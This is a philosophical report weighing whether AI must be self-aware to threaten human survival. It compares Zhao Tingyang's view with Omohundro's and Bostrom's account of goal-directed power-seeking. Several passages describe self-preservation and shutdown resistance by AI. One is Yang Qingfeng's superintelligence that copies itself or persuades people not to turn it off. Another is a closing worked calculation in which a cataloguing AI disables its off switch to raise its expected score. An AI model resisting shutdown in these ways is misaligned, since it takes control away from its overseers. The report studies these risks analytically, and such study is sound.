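# Whether advanced AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival

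## The claim and the meanings of "self-aware"

The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang argues that artificial intelligence, however capable, becomes a threat to human survival only if it becomes self-aware. On another view, based on the work of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal could seek power and destroy humanity without any self-awareness.

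Zhao works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and his view carries weight in China. Ding, in the newsletter issue *The Bostrom of China?*, reports that a political philosophy professor described him as "very influential". Like Bostrom, Zhao regards superintelligent machines as a risk to humanity's existence. Unlike Bostrom, Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, writes that the danger will come from AI's self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". This is the self-consciousness account. On the rival optimizer account, capability and a bad goal are enough to create the danger, because resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.

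A government that accepted Zhao's claim could let machines grow as powerful as it liked, provided that nobody made one self-aware. If the claim is wrong, that government could overlook a dangerous machine that wasn't self-aware.

### The necessity claim

The two accounts disagree about the necessity claim, which is that an AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival. The claim covers every AI, so it would be false if even one AI could threaten human survival without being self-aware.

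The necessity claim is easy to confuse with the claim that self-awareness is sufficient for danger (if S then T). VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, complains that people conflate the two topics "as if the former entailed the latter". He imagines a method that gives an existing AI conscious experience without changing its intelligence. The result is a conscious AI about as intelligent as a mouse, and it is hard to see how that leads to doomsday. The example counts against sufficiency but not necessity, since every dangerous machine could be conscious even if some conscious machines are harmless. Zhao doesn't need sufficiency anyway, because the super-AI he fears is self-conscious and also surpasses general AI in function, according to Zhou's review of his 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

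Another related claim is that self-awareness only raises the danger, so that P(T | S) is greater than P(T | not S). Hoel (2026) argues for something close to this in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. He wants engineers to build networks that no theory of consciousness could count as conscious, partly because a machine with good reason to believe it isn't conscious would have no selfish reason to resist shutdown. But he grants that problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend) would remain with such networks. Someone who holds the necessity claim could not accept that those problems would still threaten survival. It is also uncertain whether self-awareness raises or lowers the danger. VanRullen describes one conscious AI that spares people because it feels empathy, and another that turns on them because they mistreated it.

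Even if self-awareness made an AI much more dangerous, that would fall far short of showing that an AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival. Suppose, for illustration, that one powerful AI in a hundred is self-aware, and that self-awareness makes it ten times as dangerous as each of the others. The other ninety-nine would still account for 99/109 of the total danger, or about 91%.

The word "cannot" also needs a precise meaning. On the strong reading, a threatening AI without self-awareness is impossible. A single possible counterexample would refute that, even if nobody had built it or shown it to be likely. But the critic has to show that the counterexample is possible, and imagining a superintelligence with no self-awareness doesn't show this, just as imagining a flat triangle whose angles add up to 200 degrees doesn't refute Euclid. A defender can reply that nothing becomes that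 capable without self-awareness.

VanRullen considers one such hypothesis, "conscious supremacy", which holds that if some advanced capabilities depend on experience, non-conscious systems will reach a limit before they become dangerous. The necessity claim would then be true of experience, because dangerous capabilities would require it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue instead that organisms needed experiential awareness for higher reasoning because evolution had left them with autonomous neurological reactions. Designers of machines don't face that constraint, they argue, and could reach any level of intelligence without experiential awareness. Neither position is secure, since VanRullen offers conscious supremacy as a conjecture and the opposing argument is about what designers could do, which hasn't been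 demonstrated in a machine.

The weak version is that an AI without self-awareness is unlikely in practice to threaten human survival. Thought experiments can't settle this claim, because it depends on which systems people will build, what goals training will give them and how often they would escape control. The evidence on these questions is thin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that the evidence on power-seeking by misaligned AI leaves little room for great confidence either that the existential risk is large or that there is none. It also cites a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That figure, as the paper reports it, does not separate self-aware systems from others, so applying it to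 the weak version requires a guess about how many of the power-seeking systems would be self-aware. Defenders who give up the strong version for the weak one therefore need empirical evidence, and so far neither side has enough to establish its case.

### Three senses of "self-aware"

Whether the claim is true depends on what "self-aware" means, and the word has several meanings. The same is true of "consciousness", a related term. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1994), the philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a "mongrel concept", one word for a number of distinct phenomena. In an interview with Manson, he names four of them (phenomenal, access, reflective and self-consciousness) and calls them scientifically disparate. Three senses of "self-aware" matter in the dispute about AI, and they don't correspond exactly to Block's four.

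*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, for example if it feels pain. Block contrasts this with access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Access consciousness needs little attention here because, as VanRullen observes, something like it exists trivially in most AI systems, where the outcome of one computation feeds into another.

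*Reflective self-consciousness* is the capacity to examine and change one's own rules, goals and thinking. This sense matters most to Zhao, who worries about a machine that can reflect on its own system and so "would know how to remake its system with new rules", a description that doesn't mention experience.

A *self-model* is information about itself and its situation that a system can use. The term doesn't assume that the system has experiences. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its battery charge has a small self-model. When the information covers whether the system is in training, being tested or in real use, researchers call it situational awareness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists situational awareness among the dangerous capabilities, along with deception and power-seeking.

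Some familiar cases show how far the three can come apart.

| | Phenomenal consciousness | Reflective self-consciousness | Self-model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | no | no | no |
| Chess program | no | no | barely (which side it is playing) |
| Mouse | very probably | no | yes (its body and whereabouts) |
| Program that reads its own code | no | no, if it only reads | yes |
| Person | yes | yes | yes |

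(The entries for experience are common judgements. Nobody has an instrument that measures it, and a few theories would dispute even the thermostat.)

The mouse has experience without reflection, and the program that reads its own code has a self-model without experience. People have experience, a self-model and reflection together, so they are a poor guide to which of the three matters. No row has reflection without experience. A program that read its own code, judged its goal to be a poor one and replaced it might be an example, but it is debatable whether a program could do this without experience.

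Reflective self-consciousness requires a self-model, because a system that changes its own rules must have information about those rules, but a system can have a self-model without being reflectively self-conscious. A threatening AI with no self-model would therefore refute the necessity claim in both senses, whereas one that knew a great deal about itself but never questioned its rules would refute it only for reflection. If every power-seeking system must know that people can switch it off, that would support the necessity of a self-model but would not affect Zhao's version of the claim.

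### Goals and superintelligence

A goal-directed system selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome. Formally, it picks the action *a* with the highest E[U | *a*], where U scores outcomes. A chess program meets this definition because it generates the legal moves, estimates where each one leads and plays the move with the best prospects. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet it, because it follows a fixed rule (below 19 degrees, turn the heating on) without comparing possible actions. The definition doesn't require the chess program to *want* to win. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom VanRullen quotes, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the chess program has a little of that ability in one very narrow environment. Critics of the optimizer account can question whether goals in this thin sense are enough to support it.

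The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom (1998), who in *FAQ* applies the word to any intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. He adds that this definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious. Zhao's "super-AI", as Zhou reports, includes self-consciousness by definition. Anyone who treats the two terms as synonyms can therefore derive the necessity claim from Zhao's definition alone. The same can happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability in all areas), since some researchers consider self-awareness a necessary component of it, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

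### What counts as a threat to survival

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that writers use "existential risk" both narrowly, for human extinction, and broadly, for any large risk to the species. Grey and Segerie take a position between these, reserving the term for outcomes from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including permanent rule by machines over living people. They call a disaster catastrophic if it strikes about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery.

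The necessity claim is about survival, so it should be tested using the narrow sense of "threat", which is a system that could bring about human extinction. "Could" means that the system has the ability and that some course of behaviour would lead to extinction, even if that outcome is improbable. Most people, including Zhao, would consider permanent machine rule a disaster, but it counts as a threat here only to the extent that it gives the machine power over whether people live or die.

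Extinction could come about by more than one route, and Grey and Segerie sort the routes by cause. An AI may act against human wishes, which they call misalignment. It needn't be hostile to do so. Rendall and colleagues think the most important worry is an AI whose goals harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need, and they borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project and bears the ants no malice. (The hostile machine is a separate worry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists the robot uprising apart from the alien mind that "need not be conscious", and finds four speakers for each.)

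People may also misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask, for example to design a pathogen. And humans may lose influence slowly, as machines take over one function after another. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) treats this "gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction" as the most likely form of displacement. Grey and Segerie point out that it can happen without any single system behaving badly.

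If misuse and slow decline counted as AI threatening human survival, the necessity claim would be false, because software needs no self-awareness to help a murderous group design a pathogen. But refuting the claim this way would be too easy. Zhao recognizes that people can do harm with machines, and Ding finds AI weapons and people's alienation from one another among Zhao's near-term worries, separate from superintelligence. VanRullen reasonably excludes misuse because the danger then comes mostly from the user. A fair test therefore considers only AI acting against human wishes. Proving the necessity claim in this narrower sense would not rule out danger from misuse or slow decline.

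### Proving it for one sense and claiming it for another

The most common mistake at this stage is to show something about one sense of "self-aware" and then claim it for another. Block identified the same pattern in arguments about blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients with blindsight insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They can't use this information in deliberate reasoning or action, and several theorists concluded that the function of experience must be to make information available for reasoning. But these patients lack both experience of the line and rational access to it, so the case can't show which absence explains why they can't use the information. The theorists credited experience with what is obviously a function of access.

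An argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which VanRullen quotes, can lead to the same error. Russell argues that if you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, learning that it will also produce machine consciousness doesn't change your prediction. This is persuasive for phenomenal consciousness, because one can hold the code fixed and still ask whether running it produces experience. It doesn't work for reflective self-consciousness, because the ability to inspect and rewrite one's own rules is part of what the code does. Adding that ability changes the program and may well change the prediction, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to Zhao's claim.

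The more careful writers limit their claims to subjective experience. Rendall and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat, if consciousness means subjective experience. VanRullen discusses only phenomenal consciousness and sets self-consciousness aside, arguing that self-reference, apart from superficial cases such as a chatbot's "I", comes down to the experience of being the subject of a thought. That may be true of the feeling of being someone, but it doesn't cover rewriting one's own rules, which is something a system does regardless of what it feels. Citing either paper as a refutation of Zhao therefore repeats the mistake Block identified.

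People also confuse the meanings of "self-aware" in Zhao's favour. For example, when an experiment shows that a model can detect that it is being tested, some people conclude that the model has become capable of reflection, although the finding is about its self-model.

The rest of this report begins with the two arguments, each in its own terms. It then covers whether goals and hostility require consciousness, because if they do, the optimizer account fails at its first step. Zhao's case depends on whether a machine without self-awareness stays within the rules its makers gave it, and on whether humans can control any such machine. Rules come before control because a machine that could escape its rules would be much harder to control. The report then covers how much a power-seeking system must know about itself, and how self-awareness would affect the goals of a machine that acquired it.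 The advice to people who test AI systems comes last because it depends on all of those answers.

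## The argument that only a self-aware AI is a mortal threat

Zhao made the argument briefly in 2019, and a fuller version appeared in English in 2021. He doesn't number his premises, but they come down to five:

1. Machines have always surpassed humans in their own fields without threatening them.
2. Humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness.
3. A Turing machine cannot reflect on its preset rules or change them, so it won't become self-aware just by becoming more powerful.
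4. A self-aware AI would put its own needs and interests first.
5. All hostility comes from human desires and values, so an AI that learned them could become hostile.

He concludes that no amount of power makes an AI truly dangerous, and that "only when it achieves self-awareness does it become a mortal threat". He is talking about what machines might do of their own accord, not what people might do. He suggests that wars over longer life and higher intelligence could wipe out humanity before any super-AI does.

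### What the premises mean

Zhao uses "self-awareness" to mean reflective self-consciousness. Qin Zizhong (2022), in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("Mind and Limits of Artificial Intelligence"), quotes Zhao as attributing two abilities to it. A self-conscious being can express everything there is, so anything can become an object of its thought. It can also think about its own thinking, which lets it examine the rules it thinks by and discover their limits. Zhao connects self-reflection with language because people can use a language to describe itself, as they do in dictionaries and grammars. This helps explain why he worries about an AI that could invent a universal language of its own.

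He cites past machines as evidence that capability is harmless. He calls AlphaGo Zero, a program that beats every human at the board game Go, "nothing more than an interesting robot". He regards self-driving cars and AI doctors as useful tools, and says a future robot with many functions would be a new source of labour. In his view, people who fear AI because it surpasses them mistake its value for a danger.

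The record is accurate, but AlphaGo Zero isn't self-aware and can only choose moves on a board. Either fact could explain why it has never hurt anyone. Block made a similar complaint about blindsight, that when two things are missing at once, the case can't show which absence matters. Testing which explanation is right would require a powerful machine that acts in many fields and isn't self-aware. Zhao's multifunctional robot would be such a machine, but his account of it is a prediction, so it can't count as evidence.

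Zhao gives no separate defence of the control premise, that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, though his use of the creation story suggests why he connects control with self-awareness. In the story, God made humans self-aware and free, and could then no longer control what they thought or did. This was safe for him because he was omnipotent. People who made a self-aware AI more powerful than themselves would give up control in the same way, but without the protection of omnipotence. The story explains how a maker could lose control of a self-aware creature, but it gives no reason to think that a maker always keeps control of one that isn't self-aware.

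Zhao also supports the argument with his view that all current AI is a type of Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed table of instructions. He draws an analogy with the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. A mathematical system can produce theorems one after another, but it doesn't produce a statement about itself until someone like Gödel finds a way to make it refer to itself. In the same way, Zhao argues, no algorithm, however powerful, changes the preset rules of the machine that runs it. If the analogy holds, such a machine stays within the limits its makers set. Zhao adds that a Turing machine asked for the last decimal of pi will calculate forever, whereas a person would see that the question is hopeless and drop it.

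Zhao also distinguishes a "technological upgrade", which improves what something does, from an "existential upgrade", which turns it into a more advanced type of being. He says many viruses, fish, reptiles and mammals have evolved to function almost perfectly without an existential upgrade, and infers that scientists would probably have to build self-awareness into a machine deliberately. But humans are mammals too, and on the standard account nobody built self-awareness into their ancestors, so at least one series of functional improvements ended in an existential upgrade. Zhao admits that how a species makes that step "remains an enigma", which is a reason to be unsure whether machines could make it unaided.

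The premises about self-interest and hostility describe what a self-aware AI would be like. Zhao assumes it would also have free will, and expects it to put its own needs first and probably to delete any ethical code that people had installed. He calls humans "the most dangerous and most vile creatures on earth", because desire and emotion drive them to do harm and their values justify it. He therefore opposes giving AI a human-like mind. Humans disagree about values, so whichever values the AI learned, it would oppose the people who held different ones. Zhao wrote in 2019 that AI would be "most dangerous" if it could learn human desires, emotions and values. This implies that hostility worsens the threat, but leaves open whether an AI could be a threat without it.

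### Which premises the conclusion needs

The necessity claim needs much less than this. Write S for "it is self-aware", C for "humans can control it" and T for "it threatens human survival". For any AI:

- If not S, then C. (This is the control premise.)
- If C, then not T.
- Therefore, if not S, then not T.

The last line is the necessity claim in another form, since it means that if T, then S.

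Zhao never states the middle line, and whether it is true depends on what "can control" means. If it means only that people have the means to control a machine, they might fail to use those means and the machine might kill them, just as a driver who can control a car can still crash it. If it means that people will in fact keep the machine under control, the middle line is safe. But the argument works only if "control" has the same meaning in both lines, so the control premise would then also be a prediction about human behaviour, which makes it harder to defend.

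Zhao supports the control premise with two arguments, one from the record of past machines and one from the limits of Turing machines. If someone refuted both, the premise might still be true, but Zhao would have little left to support it.

The premises about self-interest and hostility don't support the control premise. They are reasons to think a self-aware AI would be dangerous, which is the sufficiency claim (if S, then T). Even if Zhao is right that a self-aware AI would be selfish, nothing follows about machines that aren't self-aware. This is easy to overlook because Zhao writes most vividly about the selfishness and cruelty of self-aware beings and states the control premise in one sentence.

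### Preferences and the desire for power

In one passage, Zhao comes much closer to the optimizer account than his conclusion suggests. He writes that an AI with preferences will also have prejudices, and that to act on them "it will desire power, which will be dangerous for humanity". This is close to instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for very different final goals. In both cases the AI seeks power because power helps it get what it prefers. Zhao doesn't say that the preferences have to be cruel or about humans.

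Just before this passage, Zhao says that if a super-AI ever exists, people should hope it has no emotions or values. He reasons that cruelty requires desire and emotion, and that a mind with no preferences is unlikely to form evil intentions because everything is the same to it. He compares such a mind to Buddha nature, and to the state the ancient Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi described as "I have lost myself". In Zhao's reading, the "myself" that Zhuangzi lost is his preferences and prejudices, and the "I" that remains is pure mind. Zhao also recalls the Monkey King from the classic novel *Journey to the West*, who rampaged through heaven. Locking him under a mountain didn't make him safe, because he kept his desires. The gods still thought him dangerous, and he stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood.

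This hope fits badly with the premise that a self-aware AI would put its own interests first, because a mind with no desires, values or preferences has no obvious interests. Zhao could say that self-awareness usually brings interests with it and that the Buddha-like machine is a remote exception. But he allows that the exception is possible, so in his account self-awareness alone isn't enough to make a super-AI hostile. Preferences matter as well, and with that addition the two accounts agree about most machines. The table compares them on whether a very powerful AI would seek power dangerously.

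| | Has preferences | Has no preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-aware | Dangerous on both accounts | Unlikely to be hostile (Zhao); no reason to seek power (optimizer account) |
| Not self-aware | Controllable (Zhao); dangerous (optimizer account) | Not a power-seeker on either account |

Zhao's account and the optimizer account conflict only over machines that have preferences but aren't self-aware. Zhao could deny that such machines can exist, on the ground that only a self-aware being has preferences, or he could accept that they can exist and insist that humans would control them. The control premise commits him to the second reply if any such machines exist. He doesn't say whether any do, so his dispute with the optimizer account is partly about which machines have preferences.

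The answer depends on what "preference" means. In the minimal sense used in decision theory, any goal-directed system has preferences, since it scores some outcomes higher than others. A system without preferences in this sense would score every outcome the same, so it would have no basis for choosing one action over another. It would be harmless but useless for solving problems, and Zhao wants AI to help people solve all sorts of them.

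So Zhao presumably means something stronger, perhaps a desire of the machine's own rather than a task people assigned to it. The distinction is reasonable but may not help him. A chess program captures the opponent's queen because doing so makes a win more likely, whether winning is its own desire or a goal set by a programmer. If seeking power is likewise a means to an end, an assigned task could lead a machine to seek power just as a desire could. Zhao would then need to explain why such power-seeking always stays within human control.

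### What the 2022 book adds

Zhao's book *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes the same view of the danger. It treats the arrival of super-AI as an "ontological" event, one that changes what it is to exist as a human and could end in what he calls "de-existence". According to Zhou, the book's super-AI could modify both social norms and its own programs, and would do so to suit its "needs or maximal benefits". If it invented a universal language equivalent to human language, it could use that language to reinterpret and rebuild every program system.

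The optimizer account expects any goal-directed system to maximize, whether or not it is self-aware. In the book, as Zhou describes it, a machine seeks maximal benefits once it has subjectivity and free will. Zhao therefore moves closer to the optimizer account's description of the dangerous machine but still disagrees about what produces it.

Zhou also puts the book's main claim more mildly than Zhao put his in 2021. In Zhou's summary, the dangers lie in AI's potential for self-consciousness, not its *current* capabilities. Many people who reject the necessity claim could accept that, because they worry about what later systems will be able to do. They would dispute Zhao's earlier claim that an AI without self-awareness is harmless "no matter how powerful it gets". The milder wording may be Zhou's own, so it is weak evidence that Zhao has changed his mind.

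Zhao also fears harms other than extinction. He wrote in 2021 that even a benevolent super-AI would deprive humans of their "existential sovereignty", leaving them alive but "spiritually bereft". This loss gives him a reason to forbid such an AI. It doesn't bear on whether an AI must be self-aware to threaten human survival, though, because the people in this scenario survive.

### How common the view is among Chinese philosophers

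Zhao is prominent, and Ding thought one of his essays important enough to devote a whole newsletter issue to translating it, but neither fact shows that other Chinese philosophers agree with him. The claim that only a self-aware AI could threaten human survival seems unusual in published work, and many writers on machine consciousness don't address whether an AI without consciousness could do so.

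Outside Zhao's own work, Yu Hai states the claim most clearly, in a discussion printed in the newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (2017). An engineer asked him about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would gradually bring organic humans to an end. Yu answered that the prediction assumes these beings are conscious and is completely invalid without that assumption. His reason differs from Zhao's. Yu thinks algorithms might get the better of most people, whose habits are fairly mechanical, but never of the few whose minds obey no algorithm. A machine without consciousness would therefore not be capable enough to end humanity.

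Zhao makes no such assumption, since he expects AI to become vastly more powerful than humans and says it will remain controllable anyway. Zhao and Yu also mean different things by consciousness. Yu's machine can predict what people like but can't understand why they love *Hamlet*, and that understanding has more to do with feeling than with the ability to revise one's own rules. A machine that rewrote its own rules but felt nothing would be self-aware in Zhao's sense and would lack what Yu thinks a machine needs to be dangerous.

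Qin, who comes next closest, distinguishes two public anxieties about AI. One is that ever stronger AI without self-awareness is creating a severely unequal world. The other is that AI will become self-aware and might then dominate or even end humanity. This division matches the necessity claim, but Qin uses it to describe what people worry about and doesn't argue that an AI without self-awareness couldn't end humanity.

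Qin largely accepts Zhao's definition of self-consciousness, but objects that Zhao neither showed how an AI could acquire it nor offered a way to test for it. He proposes that it could emerge in training if designers fixed some of a machine's goals and let the machine adjust the others. (Qin calls this unsupervised learning, a term that usually means learning from data without labels.) His proposal contradicts Zhao's view that scientists would probably have to implant self-awareness on purpose.

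Qin's test uses preferences. He imagines a robot forest ranger that weighs the value of its task against damage to itself. It could complete the task perfectly, for a value of 10, by destroying its own program, a loss of 10. A robot that always did this would fail the test. Later it must choose between achieving 5 with no damage and achieving 8 with hardware damage of 3, which both give a net value of 5. If training has led the robot to choose the option without damage, Qin says, it is aware of its own value, at least functionally. The full test would compare many such choices with those of ordinary people.

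However, a very simple program could make the same choice by maximizing the total and breaking ties in favour of less damage. Qin would reply that the preference has to arise in training, but its origin doesn't show that the robot can examine it. The robot might also protect its hardware only because it needs it for later tasks. The test therefore detects self-protection, which requires a self-model but not reflection in Zhao's sense. On the optimizer account, nearly any capable goal-directed system protects itself. Using the test to define self-awareness would therefore make the dangerous machines self-aware by definition, and the necessity claim too easy to prove.

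Other philosophers write about machine consciousness without saying which machines would threaten human survival. In *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness*, for example, Jiang (2019) argues that the real issue in the Chinese debate is how to distinguish intelligence from self-consciousness, not whether AI is self-conscious. He wants to settle the concepts before anyone argues about how they are related. This helps both sides about equally. If the two are distinct, Zhao can say that a more intelligent machine need not be more self-conscious, and his opponents can say that a machine could become extremely intelligent without being self-conscious.

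Wei Yidong (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How to Choose the Path of AI Development"), similarly sorts AI into forms with a mind, forms without one and forms in between, and considers which of them to build. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, argue that AI could be conscious and that humans could live in harmony with it. If they are right, self-awareness is not sufficient for danger, but it could still be necessary. Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Arrival of Post-Anthropocene Civilization and the Ultimate Question of ChatGPT"), asks whether an AI with human-like consciousness but without human limits on memory and endurance would displace humans from their dominant position. His question leaves open what an unconscious AI might do.

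The position of Yang Qingfeng, of Fudan University, is harder to classify. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI and an Ontological Inquiry"), Yang (2025) rejects the idea that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of one continuous development. He finds a technical break where AI turns from a tool into an agent, a philosophical break where a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right, and an ontological break where AI changes the way humans exist. His account of the ontological break starts from Zhao's existential upgrade, but he thinks "upgrade" suggests too smooth a change for superintelligence. He proposes an "existential leap" instead, after Kierkegaard's leap of faith, because humans might have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally.

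Yang illustrates the difference between a tool and a superintelligence with the off switch. People owe a broken tool no explanation when they throw it away, but a superintelligence facing shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself to survive, or persuade people not to turn it off. He associates superintelligence with subjectivity and the emergence of consciousness, which resembles Zhao's view. On extinction, however, he reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that digital life which learned without supervision in the real world would endanger human civilization. That warning concerns how the system learns, and Yang doesn't say the system would also have to be self-aware, so he shouldn't be counted as a supporter of the claim that self-awareness is necessary.

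Some Chinese philosophers describe the danger in terms that Zhao rejects. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), writes that further advances could produce a superintelligence that surpasses humans in intellect and other respects, and that people would then run the risk that it dominates, enslaves or even eliminates them. He gives superiority as the source of the risk, and adds no requirement of self-awareness. (Han is fairly optimistic all the same, because he expects humans to go on improving their own intellect.)

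Marxist writers tend to see the main danger in society rather than in AI's capability or self-awareness. Yuan, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, traces AI's benefits and risks to how people apply it, which depends on the mode of production. Wang Shuixing, in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* ("Artificial Intelligence and the 'New Confirmation' of Marx's Human Essence"), calls talk of AI ending humanity counterfactual and says AI will instead end capitalist wage labour.

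Doubt that AI will surpass humans may be more common than any of these positions. Bing Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center and has edited a book of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers. Her essay *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* reports that many Chinese philosophers are "simply not convinced" that machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. She gives this as one reason why existential risk has caused less panic in China than in the West. She adds that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans above everything else, and that Daoism already includes superhuman beings, its immortals. The essay reports an impression and gives no figures, but Song has worked closely with the people she describes. Philosophers who doubt that machines will ever surpass humans can dismiss the threat without arguing that only a self-aware AI could pose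 it.

Song's book also contains conflicting views on conscious machines. Gan Chunsong, a Confucian, is closest to Zhao, and fears that conscious robots would set their own goals and use their superior strength and intellect to protect those goals. Gai Fei, writing from a religious Daoist standpoint, welcomes superintelligent machines whether or not they are conscious, since they might help humans towards transcendence. Liu Fenghe, drawing on Buddhist thought, holds that machines can never have a consciousness of their own. If Liu's position and the necessity claim are both true, and use "consciousness" in the same sense, then no AI could ever threaten human survival, however powerful.

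## The argument that a goal-directed AI would seek power without self-awareness

On the optimizer account, a machine that could never become conscious might still end humanity. The account rests mainly on two papers. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals will act harmfully unless their makers design them carefully. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added two general theses about intelligence and goals. Neither paper numbers its premises, but together they supply four:

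1. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
2. Instrumental convergence: for a wide range of final goals and situations, the same means (staying in operation, keeping the same goal, gaining resources) raise the chance of success, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them.
3. Capability: some AI system will be able to get those means even if people try to stop it.
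4. The bad goal: that system's final goal will give no weight to human survival.

On this argument, a goal-directed AI would destroy humanity if it expected that to serve its goal better. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. People might interfere with it, and it could use their bodies as physical resources. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying the human species than by cooperating.

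His conclusion is more cautious than the one above. He warns that people can't "blithely assume" such a machine would leave human interests alone, but he doesn't predict that it would interfere with them. Orthogonality shows at most that a brilliant system with a terrible goal is possible. As for whether anyone will build one, he says only that a superintelligence that values nothing but pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

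If a system could satisfy all four premises without self-awareness, the strong version of the necessity claim would be false. Most objections to the optimizer account concern how likely such a system is, so they apply to the weak version.

### Where the premises use self-awareness

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, in the same way that a route planner works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. He doesn't rely on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, though it would help him. He even allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. So orthogonality doesn't use self-awareness in any sense. (Reflective self-consciousness might actually count against it, since Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a system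 intelligent enough to be dangerous could also reconsider its goals.)

Bostrom admits two limits to the thesis, neither of which involves consciousness. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence includes self-preservation, but it doesn't depend on a fear of death. If a system's goal extends into the future, the system can usually do more for that goal if it is still around to act. People tend to value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom points out that an artificial agent could place no such value on its survival and still protect itself as a means to its goal.

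Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", defined in the paper's abstract as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. He compares instrumental goals to filling out a tax return, which many people with very different aims do to avoid trouble, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

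The premise does assume a small self-model. To protect its own operation, a planning system needs some information about what keeps it running and what depends on its continuing to run.

The capability premise doesn't mention self-awareness either. A defender of Zhao could still argue that nothing becomes that capable without it, as in VanRullen's conjecture of conscious supremacy. A goal can be bad simply because it leaves something out. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players, and notes that nothing in this goal counts against murder.

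| Premise | Experience | Reflective self-consciousness | Self-model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonality | not used | not used | not used |
| Instrumental convergence | not used | not used | used, in a small way |
| Capability | not used | not used | probably useful for getting past people |
| The bad goal | not used | not used | not used |

Omohundro, however, expects powerful systems to acquire much more self-knowledge than the table requires. In the approved transcript of his 2008 talk, he argues that a system able to change its own software can permanently improve its performance, but might also permanently corrupt its goal through a careless change. It would therefore have reason to model itself in detail and write out its goal explicitly before changing anything. Such self-knowledge comes close to what Zhao means by self-awareness.

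In Omohundro's argument, the machine gains self-knowledge as a result of pursuing a goal, so a defender of the necessity claim could say that the dangerous machine is self-aware. But the machine is already goal-directed before it has any detailed model of itself, and the case for its resisting an off switch doesn't depend on self-improvement. It also examines everything except whether its final goal is worth having, so it has only part of the ability Zhao describes, and it uses that part to keep its goal fixed.

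### The off switch

A robot whose goal is to play good chess has the same reason to resist being unplugged as to buy chess books, because both serve that goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following the argument that such a robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off.

Suppose an AI system is cataloguing a library and scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. It is certain to finish if it stays on, but there is a 0.5 chance that the staff will switch it off first. It could remove that risk by disabling the switch, but the work involved would leave it with a 0.9 chance of finishing.

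- Leave the switch alone: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5
- Disable the switch: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

A system that picks the action with the higher expected score disables the switch. With these numbers, it would do so whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 0.1.

If the job is instead short enough to finish before anyone could reach the switch, leaving the switch alone gives a score of 1.0 and disabling it still gives 0.9, so the system leaves it alone. The system has the same intelligence and the same goal as before, but it no longer has a motive to disable the switch because a shutdown no longer threatens the job.

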